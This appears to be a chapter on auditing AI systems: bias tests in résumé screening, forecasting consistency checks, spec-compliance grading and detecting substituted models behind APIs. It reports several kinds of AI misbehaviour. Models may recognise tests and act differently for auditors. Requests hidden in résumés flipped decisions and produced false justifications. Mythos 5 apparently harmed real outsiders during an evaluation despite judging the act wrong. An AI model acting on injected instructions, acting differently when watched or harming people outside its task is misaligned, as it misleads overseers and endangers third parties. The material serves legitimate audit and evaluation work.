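Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that putting the identical résumés side by side is less informative. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medical care to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. When a model had to rank one profile under four names associated with different races, it declared a tie every time. When asked afterwards in an open question what such a request was for, models said it was a fairness or bias test 89% of the time.

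Those ties are weak evidence of fairness. The instructions allowed ties, and the models also tied every set of profiles that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. The models may have avoided a preference because they recognised a test, or they may have tied the candidates because the profiles were otherwise the same. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because both predict ties.

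Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the comparison. They collected rankings of four profiles of different quality, rotating the names so that each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every position. No single request contained a matched pair, but averaging over many requests gave a fair comparison. They also collected individual ratings and yes-or-no decisions. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests.

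To see what the method could detect, the researchers added artificial disparities to the medical rankings. The method measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish one of 0.10 from zero. The audit could therefore have missed a small bias. The same check is worth doing whenever an audit finds no bias.

One of their side tests shows how easily the pairing can fail. After they reworded the instructions, applications with Black names seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale, but the Black names in that sample happened to be on weaker applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared similar applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

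A candidate's position in the list mattered at least as much as any name. Candidates listed first gained an average of 0.11 ranks.

The order of candidates had a stronger effect in *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026). The researchers wrote 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. For each job, they started with a résumé that met all the requirements, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones to create the others. Four open models assessed the résumés in six ways: a yes-or-no decision, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a comparison of two candidates and a ranking of four. When comparing two candidates, all four models chose the stronger candidate more often if that candidate came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the stronger candidate less than half the time if that candidate came first. The researchers also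 tested the lists of four in all 24 possible orders, and the strongest candidate did best when listed last.

One audit found that candidates listed first had an advantage, and the other found that candidates listed last did, so an auditor can't assume which position helps. Auditors can correct for this by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same candidate wins both times.

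Roy and colleagues also tested names. They found no significant difference between surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which India's constitution protects, and other surnames. They then tried 400 first names associated with five racial or ethnic groups. Three models showed no significant differences, but Nemotron showed 29. For the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé, its median score was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's. Roy and colleagues summarise their results as little or no bias in any of the models, which seems to understate the differences they found in Nemotron.

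They also list some striking cases. GPT-OSS-120B scored one weakened résumé 55 under the name Pooja Nadar, whose surname is in the protected group, and 78 under the name Pooja Duraisamy. But they picked these cases after seeing the results, and other cases went the opposite way. The examples are therefore better evidence of arbitrary scoring than of caste bias.

### When a rewrite changes the meaning

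A vendor whose product fails one of these tests can reply that the alteration changed the meaning, so the result should have changed too. This is often true. Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 failures by hand and judged only 62% of them to be real faults. If that share held for all their tests, the average failure rate would drop from 18% to about 11%. Most false alarms came from the alterations. For example, an automatic misspelling turned the "capital" of Chile into the "apitpul". Others occurred because the software that compared the answers sometimes treated two ways of saying "unknown" as different.

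Rewording a résumé can change its meaning in subtler ways. "Supported the product launch" and "drove the product launch" describe the same event, but the second claims more responsibility. A program that checks only whether skills, dates and job titles stayed the same would miss this change and accept the rewrite.

People can catch some of these errors. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, used language models to write their test résumés, then read 80 of the pairs and removed four that contained minor errors. That 5% error rate is tolerable if a system fails half its tests, but it could account for much of a 10% flip rate. The auditor should read every pair that flipped and a sample of those that did not. An auditor who read only the flips would remove errors that count against the vendor but leave in any that count in its favour.

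Checkers may also see what they expect. Roy and colleagues asked experts to compare original résumés with versions meant to be stronger or weaker. The original was always on the left, with the edits highlighted. Even with these clues, only 79.6% of the 186 judgements agreed with the intended direction, so some edits may not have changed the candidates' merit as planned.

Blind ratings are a stricter check. The auditor randomly assigns each recruiter to rate either the original or the rewrite, without telling them that another version exists. If the two versions get about the same ratings, the vendor will struggle to argue that the rewrite changed the applicant's qualifications. The auditor needs enough recruiters to rule out a meaningful difference in ratings.

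Writing several versions of each résumé also helps the auditor tell whether one badly worded rewrite changed the decision. If an applicant advances with the original and four of five rewrites, the remaining rewrite may contain a misleading phrase. If decisions vary more across all the rewrites than across repeat runs, a single bad phrase probably isn't the cause. But McNemar's test assumes independent pairs, and rewrites of the same résumé aren't independent, so the auditor should use one rewrite per applicant or a method that groups the results by applicant.

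Changing a name does not change the qualifications, but it can signal more than the auditor intended. Vecchione and colleagues note that it is hard to find a name that signals only the characteristic being tested. A name may also suggest social class, age or a foreign background. Using many names for each group makes it less likely that one unusual name will determine the result, but it does not help if most of a group's names share the same association. The order test largely avoids this problem because swapping two candidates does not change the text of either résumé.

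### A system that never changes its answer

A résumé scorer that rejects everyone passes every test in which the two outputs have to match. Its flip rate is zero for every change of wording, layout or name, because it ignores everything in the résumé, including the qualifications. Less extreme systems can also pass with a wrong answer to the original question, as happened in about 27% of the tests that Cho and colleagues ran.

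An auditor therefore also needs changes that should affect the result. Castleman and colleagues tested both kinds. They collected 186 job descriptions and generated résumés that met exactly the stated requirements. They added or removed one to three qualifications to create better or worse candidates. To create equally qualified candidates, they reworded the résumés and attached different names, awards or memberships. Nine models from 2024 and 2025 compared candidates from a set of 6,809 pairs, with the option of declining to choose. The table shows some of the results for software engineering jobs.

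| Model | Chose the better candidate | Declined to choose between equals |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72% | 96% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 96% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 18% |

Llama 3.3 70B did nearly as well as GPT-5 on equally qualified candidates, but it declined to choose far too often when one candidate was better. Across all the jobs, when one candidate had a single extra qualification, it chose that candidate no more than half the time, and 94% of its errors were refusals to choose. Gemma nearly always found the better candidate, but it also picked a winner in 63% of the pairs that were equally qualified.

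The balance between these faults can depend on the employer's instructions. When Castleman and colleagues reworded the prompt by hand, Gemma declined to choose between equal candidates 89% of the time, up from 37%, but it chose the better candidate only 69% of the time, down from 96%. An auditor who measured only the first rate would have seen a large improvement and missed the drop in the second.

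Refusals can also hide a preference. When Castleman and colleagues removed the option to decline, the models overall chose white men least often from equally qualified pairs, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. If an employer's system has to pick someone, the auditor should test it without the option to decline.

A yes-or-no output can make a system look more consistent than it is. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from each résumé that had met all the requirements. The average score out of 100 from every model fell for at least 13 of the 14 jobs. But when the models gave yes-or-no decisions, Nemotron shortlisted the weakened résumés less often for only 2 jobs, and MiniMax-M3 for 5. For a software engineering job, the average score MiniMax-M3 gave fell from 72.0 to 59.5, but it shortlisted both versions every time.

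Such a system would probably do very well when an auditor changed only names or layouts. The audit criteria should therefore set a minimum response to changes that matter as well as a maximum flip rate for changes that don't. For the résumé scorer, they might require that changing the layout flips no more than 2% of decisions beyond the noise baseline, and that the scorer rejects at least 90% of previously advancing applicants when the auditor removes a qualification the employer calls essential.

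## Checking that answers fit each other, the stated reasons and the published rules

A system can repeat its answers perfectly, ignore every irrelevant detail and still contradict itself when the auditor asks two different questions. Suppose a forecasting model gives a probability of 0.7 that a new bridge will open by 2030 and, in a separate session, a probability of 0.5 that it will not. The bridge will either open by then or not, so the two probabilities should add up to 1. They add up to 1.2, so the auditor can tell that at least one of them is wrong without waiting to see whether the bridge opens.

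The auditor can also work out a minimum size for the mistake. Whatever the true probability is, the errors in the two figures add up to at least 0.2, so one of the figures must be off by at least 0.1.

### How a bettor could profit from the contradiction

A bettor could make money from this pair without knowing anything about bridges. If the model traded at its own probabilities, it would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the bridge opens and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. The bettor would sell the model both tickets for $1.20, pay out $1 on whichever one wins, and keep 20 cents. If the probabilities added up to less than 1, the bettor would buy both tickets instead.

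Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a measure of inconsistency. They imagine a market that starts at the model's probabilities and changes its prices as the bettor trades. The score is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee whatever happens. For an event and its negation, this is

V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)),

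where a and b are the two probabilities and log is the natural logarithm. For 0.7 and 0.5, the bettor does best by moving the prices to about 0.60 and 0.40, which earns 4.3 cents either way. The profit is smaller than 20 cents because the prices move against the bettor during the trade.

The formula is more complicated than measuring how far the sum is from 1, but it treats extreme probabilities more sensibly. For example, 0.5 and 0.6 add up to 1.1, and 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.9, so both pairs are off by 0.1. The second pair is arguably much worse, since it puts the chance that the event will not happen at both 11% and 1%. It scores about 0.057, compared with 0.010 for the first pair. The formula also scores different kinds of check in the same unit, so an auditor can add up the results.

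### Where the checks came from

These tests of forecasting models grew out of *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023), which looked for ways to find mistakes in systems that outperform people. One was the chess engine Leela, which rates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or mirroring a position with no pawns and no castling cannot change who is winning. The researchers rotated or mirrored 200,000 such positions, and Leela's ratings of the original and changed versions differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases. A search designed to find bad cases found up to nine times as many severe failures as random sampling did.

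They also put forecasting questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. The table shows how often each model's answers strongly violated a rule.

| Check | What should hold | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances that an event will and won't happen add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording the question leaves the probability alone | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | The predicted 100-metre world record never gets slower in later years | 42.0% | 16.0% |
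| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

A strong violation is one that scores above 0.2, but the rows use different scales. For negation, the sum must differ from 1 by more than 0.2. For Bayes' rule, the score is the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 0.04 is enough. The high figures in the last row therefore come partly from a stricter threshold. Randomness explains little of the inconsistency. Fluri and colleagues measured it by asking identical questions four times, and it accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations in the paraphrase test.

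Paleka and colleagues extended the list to ten checks. One is that if A implies B, then B must be at least as likely as A. Another is that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, must equal the chance of both. On questions from prediction markets, o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed 58% of the negation checks and 41% of the conditional ones. These rates cannot be compared directly with GPT-4's, because the later study allowed only about half as large a discrepancy for probabilities near the middle of the scale. All these models are now old and their failure rates are only of historical interest, but the same checks can be used on newer models because the rules of probability apply to any forecaster.

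More inconsistent forecasters also tended to be less accurate. Paleka and colleagues compared each forecaster's total inconsistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and what happened. The correlation ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Correlations for individual checks varied much more, reaching 0.92 for the conditional check but falling to −0.36 for the negation check on questions drawn from news articles. An auditor who runs only the negation check, which is the easiest to build, may learn very little about accuracy.

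A vendor can also train or instruct a model to pass a particular check. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer the two together. Its negation failures fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but its paraphrase failures rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. In the later study, a forecaster built to correct its own contradictions became more consistent on the checks it corrected for, but not reliably on the others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. The auditor should therefore keep some checks secret from the vendor.

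### Rankings that go round in a circle

Rankings have to be consistent too. If a résumé screener ranks Ana above Ben and Ben above Chloe, it should rank Ana above Chloe, a property called transitivity. The auditor has the screener compare every pair in each group of three and counts the groups in which the rankings form a circle.

Some circles appear by chance. A screener that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a circle in a quarter of the groups. Even if the screener has an underlying order and each comparison follows it with probability p, a circle appears with probability p(1 − p), which is 9% when p is 0.9. The auditor therefore first needs a noise baseline for the individual comparisons.

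Other circles are systematic. Suppose the screener prefers whichever candidate is ahead on two of these three criteria:

| | Experience | Skills | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Ben | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Chloe | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |

Ben beats Ana on skills and education, Chloe beats Ben on experience and education, and Ana beats Chloe on experience and skills. The screener will repeat these results every time. If the employer compares two candidates and then puts the winner against the third, whoever is left out of the first comparison gets the job.

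### Scores that move the wrong way

In a monotonic relation, more of one thing never produces less of another. For example, an extra qualification should never lower an applicant's score, and an extra crime should never help a defendant get bail. Fluri and colleagues tested the bail example on GPT-3.5-turbo, using the records of 1,560 real suspects and ten altered versions of each. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record but granted it when the record was worse.

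Newer models can still fail this kind of test. In their audit of four models that rate résumés, Roy and colleagues removed a single required qualification and averaged the scores from 20 runs. The average fell for all 14 jobs with GPT-OSS-120B, but for only 11 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra. For one software engineering job, they estimated that removing the evidence of automated testing raised DeepSeek's score by about two points. They give no margin of error, so the rise may be noise. Still, removing the evidence of database skills lowered the same applicant's score by about four points, so the model at least did not treat the two requirements alike.

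They also checked whether each model's scores agreed with its own yes-or-no decisions, using the cut-off score that best reproduced those decisions. Nemotron's scores predicted its decisions with 98.7% accuracy (averaged over the applicants it shortlisted and those it rejected), compared with only 78.4% for DeepSeek. An employer that switched DeepSeek from decisions to scores would therefore change the outcome for many applicants, even with the best possible cut-off. The best cut-off also ranged from 53 to 73 between models, so an employer that replaces its model cannot safely keep its old one.

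### Comparing the decision with the stated reason

Many systems give a reason with each decision. The auditor compares that reason with the applicant's file and with the decision. Suppose an employer requires two years' experience and a driving licence. If the system rejects someone for having no licence when the résumé lists one, the reason contradicts the file. If it reports that someone meets both requirements but rejects them anyway, the reason contradicts the decision. People can check a few hundred cases like these by hand, as long as the employer's rules make clear what the decision should be.

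Results can vary a lot between models. Roy and colleagues removed required qualifications from résumés and asked models to mark each qualification as present, absent or unclear. DeepSeek detected 87% of the removals, while MiniMax-M3 detected only 26%. A stated reason based on MiniMax-M3's assessment could easily credit an applicant with a skill the résumé no longer lists.

The researchers also tried to change the models' decisions with improper requests, some from users without the authority to make them and some hidden in résumés. In 2,191 comparisons, the model's ordinary decision was the opposite of the one requested. The request reversed the decision 93 times, and each time a new fault appeared in the justification. This is not very surprising, because a model can shortlist a résumé that fails the requirements only by misreporting the résumé or contradicting its own assessment. The other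 2,098 comparisons are more informative, because in 8 of them the decision stayed the same but the justification still went wrong, which an auditor who looked only at decisions would have missed.

Even when the stated reason fits both the file and the decision, it may not have caused the decision. A system could reject people because of their postcode and then search each résumé for a missing requirement to cite. Most résumés lack something, so every stated reason could be true and sufficient, and the postcode would never appear. Roy and colleagues therefore claim only that their test measures visible agreement, not whether an explanation reflects the model's internal computation.

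The auditor can test a stated reason by changing the fact it cites. Suppose the system rejects 100 applicants and gives a missing driving licence as the only reason each time. The auditor adds a licence to each résumé and runs the system again. If 95 of the applicants now advance, the missing licence probably did keep them out. If only 10 advance, and 4 would have done so through random variation alone, something else was keeping most of them out. The auditor should also remove the licence from applicants who advanced and see whether the system now rejects them. These tests show whether the licence affects the decision, but they cannot show that the written explanation describes how the system reached it, because a system could respond to both the licence and the postcode while mentioning only the licence.

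### Turning a published rule into test cases

Some developers publish specifications of how their models should behave, and platforms publish policies on what they allow, but a system may not follow them. In April 2025, for example, an update to GPT-4o made the model more likely to flatter users, contrary to OpenAI's own specification.

To test a rule, the auditor must first decide what would break it. OpenAI's specification included a clause that refusals should typically be a single sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching, except in some risky situations. The auditor can count sentences and give graders examples of preaching. "Typically" is harder to test because it can't be checked on a single answer, so the auditor has to choose a rate, such as 90% of refusals. The test cases should include requests the model ought to refuse, risky situations where a short refusal would be wrong,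 and ordinary requests it ought to answer. The ordinary requests keep a model from scoring well by refusing everything in one polite sentence.

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) automated this process for 16 models from six developers. The researchers divided three sets of published rules, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, into 118 statements. GPT-4.1 invented situations in which each statement would matter and wrote prompts for them, and the researchers kept 20 prompts per statement. Language models then judged whether each answer complied.

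The main test had each developer's model grade its own answers against that developer's rules. Anthropic scored 0.816, OpenAI 0.759 and Google 0.64. A developer could not easily blame the grader for a bad result, since the grader is its own model. A good result is less convincing, because a model that misunderstands a rule may break it and then grade its own answer as compliant.

The researchers chose prompts that would produce a mixture of good and bad answers, so these scores do not estimate how often the models break their rules in normal use. A score of 0.759, for example, does not mean that a quarter of ordinary conversations violate OpenAI's specification. The scores are also a poor way to rank the developers, because each developer's models were tested against different rules. Google's rules came from a 2022 paper about an earlier chatbot called Sparrow, and the company may never have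 trained its later models to follow them. Newer models have since replaced all the ones tested.

Results for individual rules are even less certain. If a model complies on 15 of 20 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for its compliance rate runs from about 53% to 89%. The auditor can use a low score to decide which rules to examine with a larger sample, but should not report it as a finding on its own.

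### When the rule or the grader is at fault

Most of the models scored badly on OpenAI's rule about preventing imminent harm. Ahmed and colleagues read the graders' explanations and found that answers had failed because they gave CPR instructions. The rule required models to try to prevent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Someone whose father has just collapsed needs the instructions, so the models arguably did the right thing.

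The researchers say the graders followed the rule's narrow wording at the expense of its purpose. But the graders were probably right that the answers broke the rule as written. The auditor should report this as a fault in the rule, because recording it as a fault in the model would encourage the developer to make the model less helpful in an emergency.

To find out how much the results depend on the grader, at least two people should grade a sample of the answers independently. Suppose they grade 200 answers and get these results:

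| | Second grader: complies | Second grader: violates |
|---|---|---|
| First grader: complies | 150 | 15 |
| First grader: violates | 15 | 20 |

The two graders agree on 85% of the answers, and both put compliance at 82.5%. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.48. Each grader found 35 violations, and they agreed on 20 of them. Compliance is 90% if an answer fails only when both graders object, and 75% if one objection is enough. That 15-point range is wider than the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI in the *SpecEval* results.

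For the same reason, the auditor should compare two graders answer by answer, since they can produce similar averages while failing different answers. Ahmed and colleagues found that averaging the grades from three developers' models gave scores close to those from each developer's own model. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that the models failed the same answers. The auditor should discuss the disagreements, rewrite the grading instructions and test them on fresh answers. A model can grade the rest once it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. If people cannot agree on what a rule means, no grader can settle whether the system follows it, so the auditor should ask the developer to clarify the rule.

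### Judging an act and carrying it out

Asking a model about a rule does not show whether it will follow the rule during a task. In July 2026, during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took harmful action against real people uninvolved in the test. The institute's investigation, published in October, replayed the situation in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

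The researchers started each replay from the same point in the task, either letting the model continue or asking it about the action it was about to take. They also varied the amount of evidence that the target was a real outsider. With more evidence, the model more often answered that the action would harm a real person and was outside its task. But when left to continue, it carried out the action just as often as it did with less evidence.

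Six of the seven models compared showed this kind of gap, although its size depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the person was real, just three models showed a clear gap. An auditor should therefore try several wordings and report all of them. The experiment covered only cybersecurity exercises, and some models may have behaved differently because they recognised a test. It is still good evidence that asking a model about the rules cannot replace testing what it does. The experiment also started both kinds of run from the same point, which is worth copying because a difference in the information available to the model could otherwise explain the gap.

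### Consistent but false answers

A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the paraphrase check, and it passes the negation check because 0.5 and 0.5 add up to 1. It fails the conditional check because it gives 0.5 for both events happening, when its other answers imply 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster without a consistent picture of the world would find it difficult to pass many different checks.

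Consistent answers can still be wrong. A model whose answers all described the same imaginary world, with a probability of 1 for everything that happens there and 0 for everything else, would pass all ten checks. Its answers would contain no contradictions that guaranteed a bettor a profit, so the bettor would need to know something about the real world to make money from its errors.

The same can happen with a benefits chatbot that uses last year's income limit. Its answers to different applicants agree, it cites the limit as its reason, and every decision follows from that reason. An auditor would find the error by comparing the chatbot's limit with the one on the agency's website, unless the website was also out of date.

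## Checking that the tested system is the one people use

An audit result applies only if the system the auditor tested matches the one people use. The two can differ if the vendor changes the system after the test, a supplier runs a different model from the one it advertises, or the system responds differently to an auditor than to an ordinary user. For example, if an auditor reports the benefits chatbot's outdated income limit and the agency corrects it the following Monday, the report was right but no longer describes the chatbot in use. Favourable results can also go out of date this way.

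### When the system changes after the test

Even serious changes can go unnoticed. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2025, faults in Anthropic's servers degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, although at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model.

An auditor can look for changes in the system with a fixed probe set, a saved set of inputs to send again later with the same settings. For the résumé scorer, the set might be 500 résumés that resemble real applications. The auditor runs them twice on the first day to get the noise baseline, then again after three months. Since the résumés are identical, any difference beyond the baseline must come from the system.

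Fresh samples are less conclusive. Suppose a system that decides benefit claims approves 50 of 500 claims in March and 80 of a new 500 in September, so the approval rate rises from 10% to 16%. To see whether chance could explain the rise, the auditor calculates

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, n₁ and n₂ are the sample sizes and p is the rate for both samples together, here 130/1,000 or 0.13. This gives 0.06/0.0213, or about 2.8. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, chance would produce a difference this large only about 0.5% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the rise is roughly 2 to 10 percentage points.

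The approval rate has therefore almost certainly risen, but the system may not have changed. For example, a factory might have closed in August and left more people with strong claims. To separate the two explanations, the auditor can run the March claims through the September system, much as the New York auditors later rescored old text.

Rescoring the March claims also shows whose decisions changed, which two fresh samples cannot do because nobody appears in both. Suppose the September system approves 80 of the March claims instead of 50. It may have kept all 50 approvals and added 30. Or it may have rejected all 50 and approved 80 other people, in which case 130 decisions changed. (For the same claims run twice, the right test of the change in the rate is McNemar's, since the z formula assumes separate samples.)

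The agency should respond differently to a change in the average than to changes in individual decisions. A higher average means that the system has become more lenient or the claims have become stronger, which matters for the budget. When individual decisions change, the result depended on when a person applied, so the agency may need to reconsider claims that the old version refused. Some of those changes will be noise, because with a baseline of 4%, about 20 of the 500 decisions would change without any update.

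A vendor that learns which résumés are in a probe set can store the answers or tune the system to those résumés, so the auditor should keep the set secret and perhaps replace a fifth of it each time. Replacing some of the set also keeps it realistic as applicants change how they write.

A version log helps explain the changes found with a probe set. It should give the date of every change to the model, its instructions, its settings, the documents it searches and the cut-off for decisions. But many vendors rent their model from a supplier through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, and they can log only the changes they know about.

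In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints (each one model as offered by one provider) every hour for more than four months. They identified 37 suspected changes. When they asked some of the providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. An auditor should therefore check whether the vendor's contract requires its supplier to announce changes.

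These figures average 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, which can also help auditors choose a retest date. If changes came at random and at that rate everywhere, an endpoint would have a 19% chance of changing within three months of an audit and a 58% chance within a year. But the rates varied widely, from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. The researchers also counted only large shifts and could not confirm that each was real.

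A yearly audit is too infrequent for some suppliers. The auditor might have the results expire after three months and require an earlier retest whenever a new version appears in the log.

### When the supplier runs a different model

A supplier can save money by answering some or all requests with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. It can also compress the advertised model through quantization, which stores the model's weights less precisely. A user who sees only the answers would struggle to notice either.

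*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) is the usual starting point for detecting this. It treats the problem as a statistical comparison of two sources of text. The method works for models whose developers publish the weights, because the auditor can run the same model on another computer as a reference. The method has five steps.

1. Choose the prompts. The researchers took 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles in five languages and asked for a continuation of each.
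2. Collect answers from both sources. They drew an average of ten continuations per prompt from the API and ten from the reference weights, with the same settings.
3. Measure how alike two answers to the same prompt are, by counting the positions at which both have the same character or token.
4. Compare the similarity within each source with the similarity between them, using D = A + B − 2C. Here A is the average similarity of two reference answers, B is that of two API answers, and C is that of one answer from each.
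5. Find out how large D would be by chance. They drew both samples from the reference weights 1,000 times and calculated D each time. An API fails if its own D is larger than 95% of these.

If two answers match at 30% of positions on average, whichever sources they come from, D is 0.30 + 0.30 − 0.60 = 0. Suppose instead that the API's answers are less varied than they should be, so they match each other at 38% of positions but match the reference answers at only 29%. The reference answers still match each other at 30%, so D is 0.30 + 0.38 − 0.58 = 0.10. The auditor then checks whether chance often produces a value that high.

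In trials with known alterations, including quantization, the method had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. It nearly always detected a switch to an unrelated model, but its detection rate for switches between two Llama models was sometimes only about 75%. This weakness matters because a smaller model from the same family is an obvious substitute.

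Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, with a stricter false-alarm limit of 1%. Eleven failed. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5-Turbo, a different company's model, was. A failure does not show that the answers are worse, though. On programming problems, larger differences in the text went only moderately with larger differences in accuracy. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this, and the researchers did not share the results with any provider before publication.)

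Later methods are cheaper to run repeatedly. Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply, and compared the average probabilities from two periods. Averaging removes most of the small random variation between requests.

Their 2026 method needs only the output text. It relies on near ties between tokens, which make a model's output vary even at temperature zero. The auditor sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different first words. Even a slight change to the model usually breaks such a tie, and one word then appears every time. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints this way for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes also appears in Together AI's public changelog. The company had redirected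 requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different one.

A supplier might also substitute a cheaper model for only a tenth of requests, which Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, set out to detect. The auditor runs the advertised model locally and calculates how improbable each of the API's answers is under it:

z = Σ(s − H) / √ΣV,

where s is the improbability of each token (the negative logarithm of its probability), H is the average improbability to expect at that point, V is the variance, and the sums run over the answer. An honest supplier's settings, such as an unusual temperature, tend to shift all the answers together. The method therefore first finds the temperature that brings the scores as close as possible to zero overall. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. In one set of tests, the supplier failed if more than 7 of 200 answers did.

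The table compares the methods. AUC is the probability that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The yearly costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare samples of answers (2024) | Reference weights, or earlier answers from the same API | Under $1 per audit | 77.4% median power with 5% false alarms |
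| Track token probabilities (2025) | An API that returns probabilities, as 23% did on OpenRouter | $0.14 a year | AUC of 0.915 |
| Repeat near-tied prompts (2026) | Text of the answers | $2.20 a year | AUC of 0.90 |
| Count improbable answers (2026) | Reference weights | Under $0.16 per audit, plus a few minutes of computing | At least 69% power against 10% substitution in 13 of 16 settings, with at most 6.9% false alarms |

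For comparison, the 2024 method would cost $67 a year to reach an AUC of 0.88 in the tests of near-tied prompts, so it is better suited to occasional checks than to constant monitoring. It also never detected 10% substitution when Mei and colleagues adjusted it to tolerate the same range of honest settings as their own method. They were comparing rivals with their own company's product, but the older method was built for an easier problem than detecting partial substitution.

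The two cheap methods can detect that a system has changed, but they can't determine whether the change matters. Both can often detect a single step of extra training, which might not alter any résumé decisions. The auditor could run one of them every day and send the full probe set only when it detects a change.

A test can flag an honest supplier. One supplier openly added its own instructions to every request, and Mei and colleagues' method flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Repeating the test would repeat the false alarm, so the auditor should ask for the supplier's settings before accusing it of substituting another system.

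A pass also doesn't prove that the supplier is honest. Mei and colleagues' method almost never detected one substitute, an earlier release of the advertised model, when the answers were long. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest supplier might recognise test queries and send them to the advertised model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the 2024 method to three unofficial resellers of well-known models, cautions that passing shows a match only on the samples tested.

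Auditors who cannot choose the prompts have fewer options. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes identifying the model from the reasoning summaries that some services show to users. An auditor could apply this method to past conversations.

### When the system responds to the person asking

Even the right version of the right model may behave differently for an auditor than for other users. The most direct evidence is Transluce's August 2026 experiment, mentioned earlier. For *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues created 280 user identities in four equal groups: prominent people in AI, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. They kept the tasks the same and gave Claude each identity through an email address and a short memory file, as a real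 coding tool might.

Claude predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded other answers and responded to borderline requests, such as a question about how to create a convincing hoax for educational purposes. None of these tasks related to who was asking, and each had about 100 items.

The average effects were small. Compared with ordinary users, prominent AI figures made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and lowered its estimated chance of solving a problem by 1.5 points. Claude also graded their answers 0.11 points lower out of 10, and reasoned before answering more often, by 4 points on the dilemmas and 10 on the borderline requests. Invented employees of the same organisations shifted its behaviour in the same direction, but by less. An auditor with an address at a known testing organisation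 might therefore get slightly more cautious answers than a member of the public, even if the model has never encountered the auditor's name.

The averages also hid larger differences between individuals. Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they seemed to come from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, and 14 points more likely when they seemed to come from another well-known researcher. Zhong and colleagues stress that these effects almost certainly arose by accident in training and are not evidence of anything about the people named.

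The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several companies. Twenty-two expressed less confidence in their own predictions when the user seemed to be Askell, and the drop was statistically significant for 16. A full repeat with another company's model, GLM-5.2, again produced small average shifts, but different people had the largest effects, so an auditor can't simply avoid a few famous names.

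It is less clear how much this matters for a résumé scorer. The experiment mostly measured what models said about themselves and how they judged answers, not how well they did important work. In a pilot, the researchers also dropped several tasks that showed no effect, and most of these had fairly objective answers, so a scorer that checks for a driving licence may be less affected than one that rates "leadership potential".

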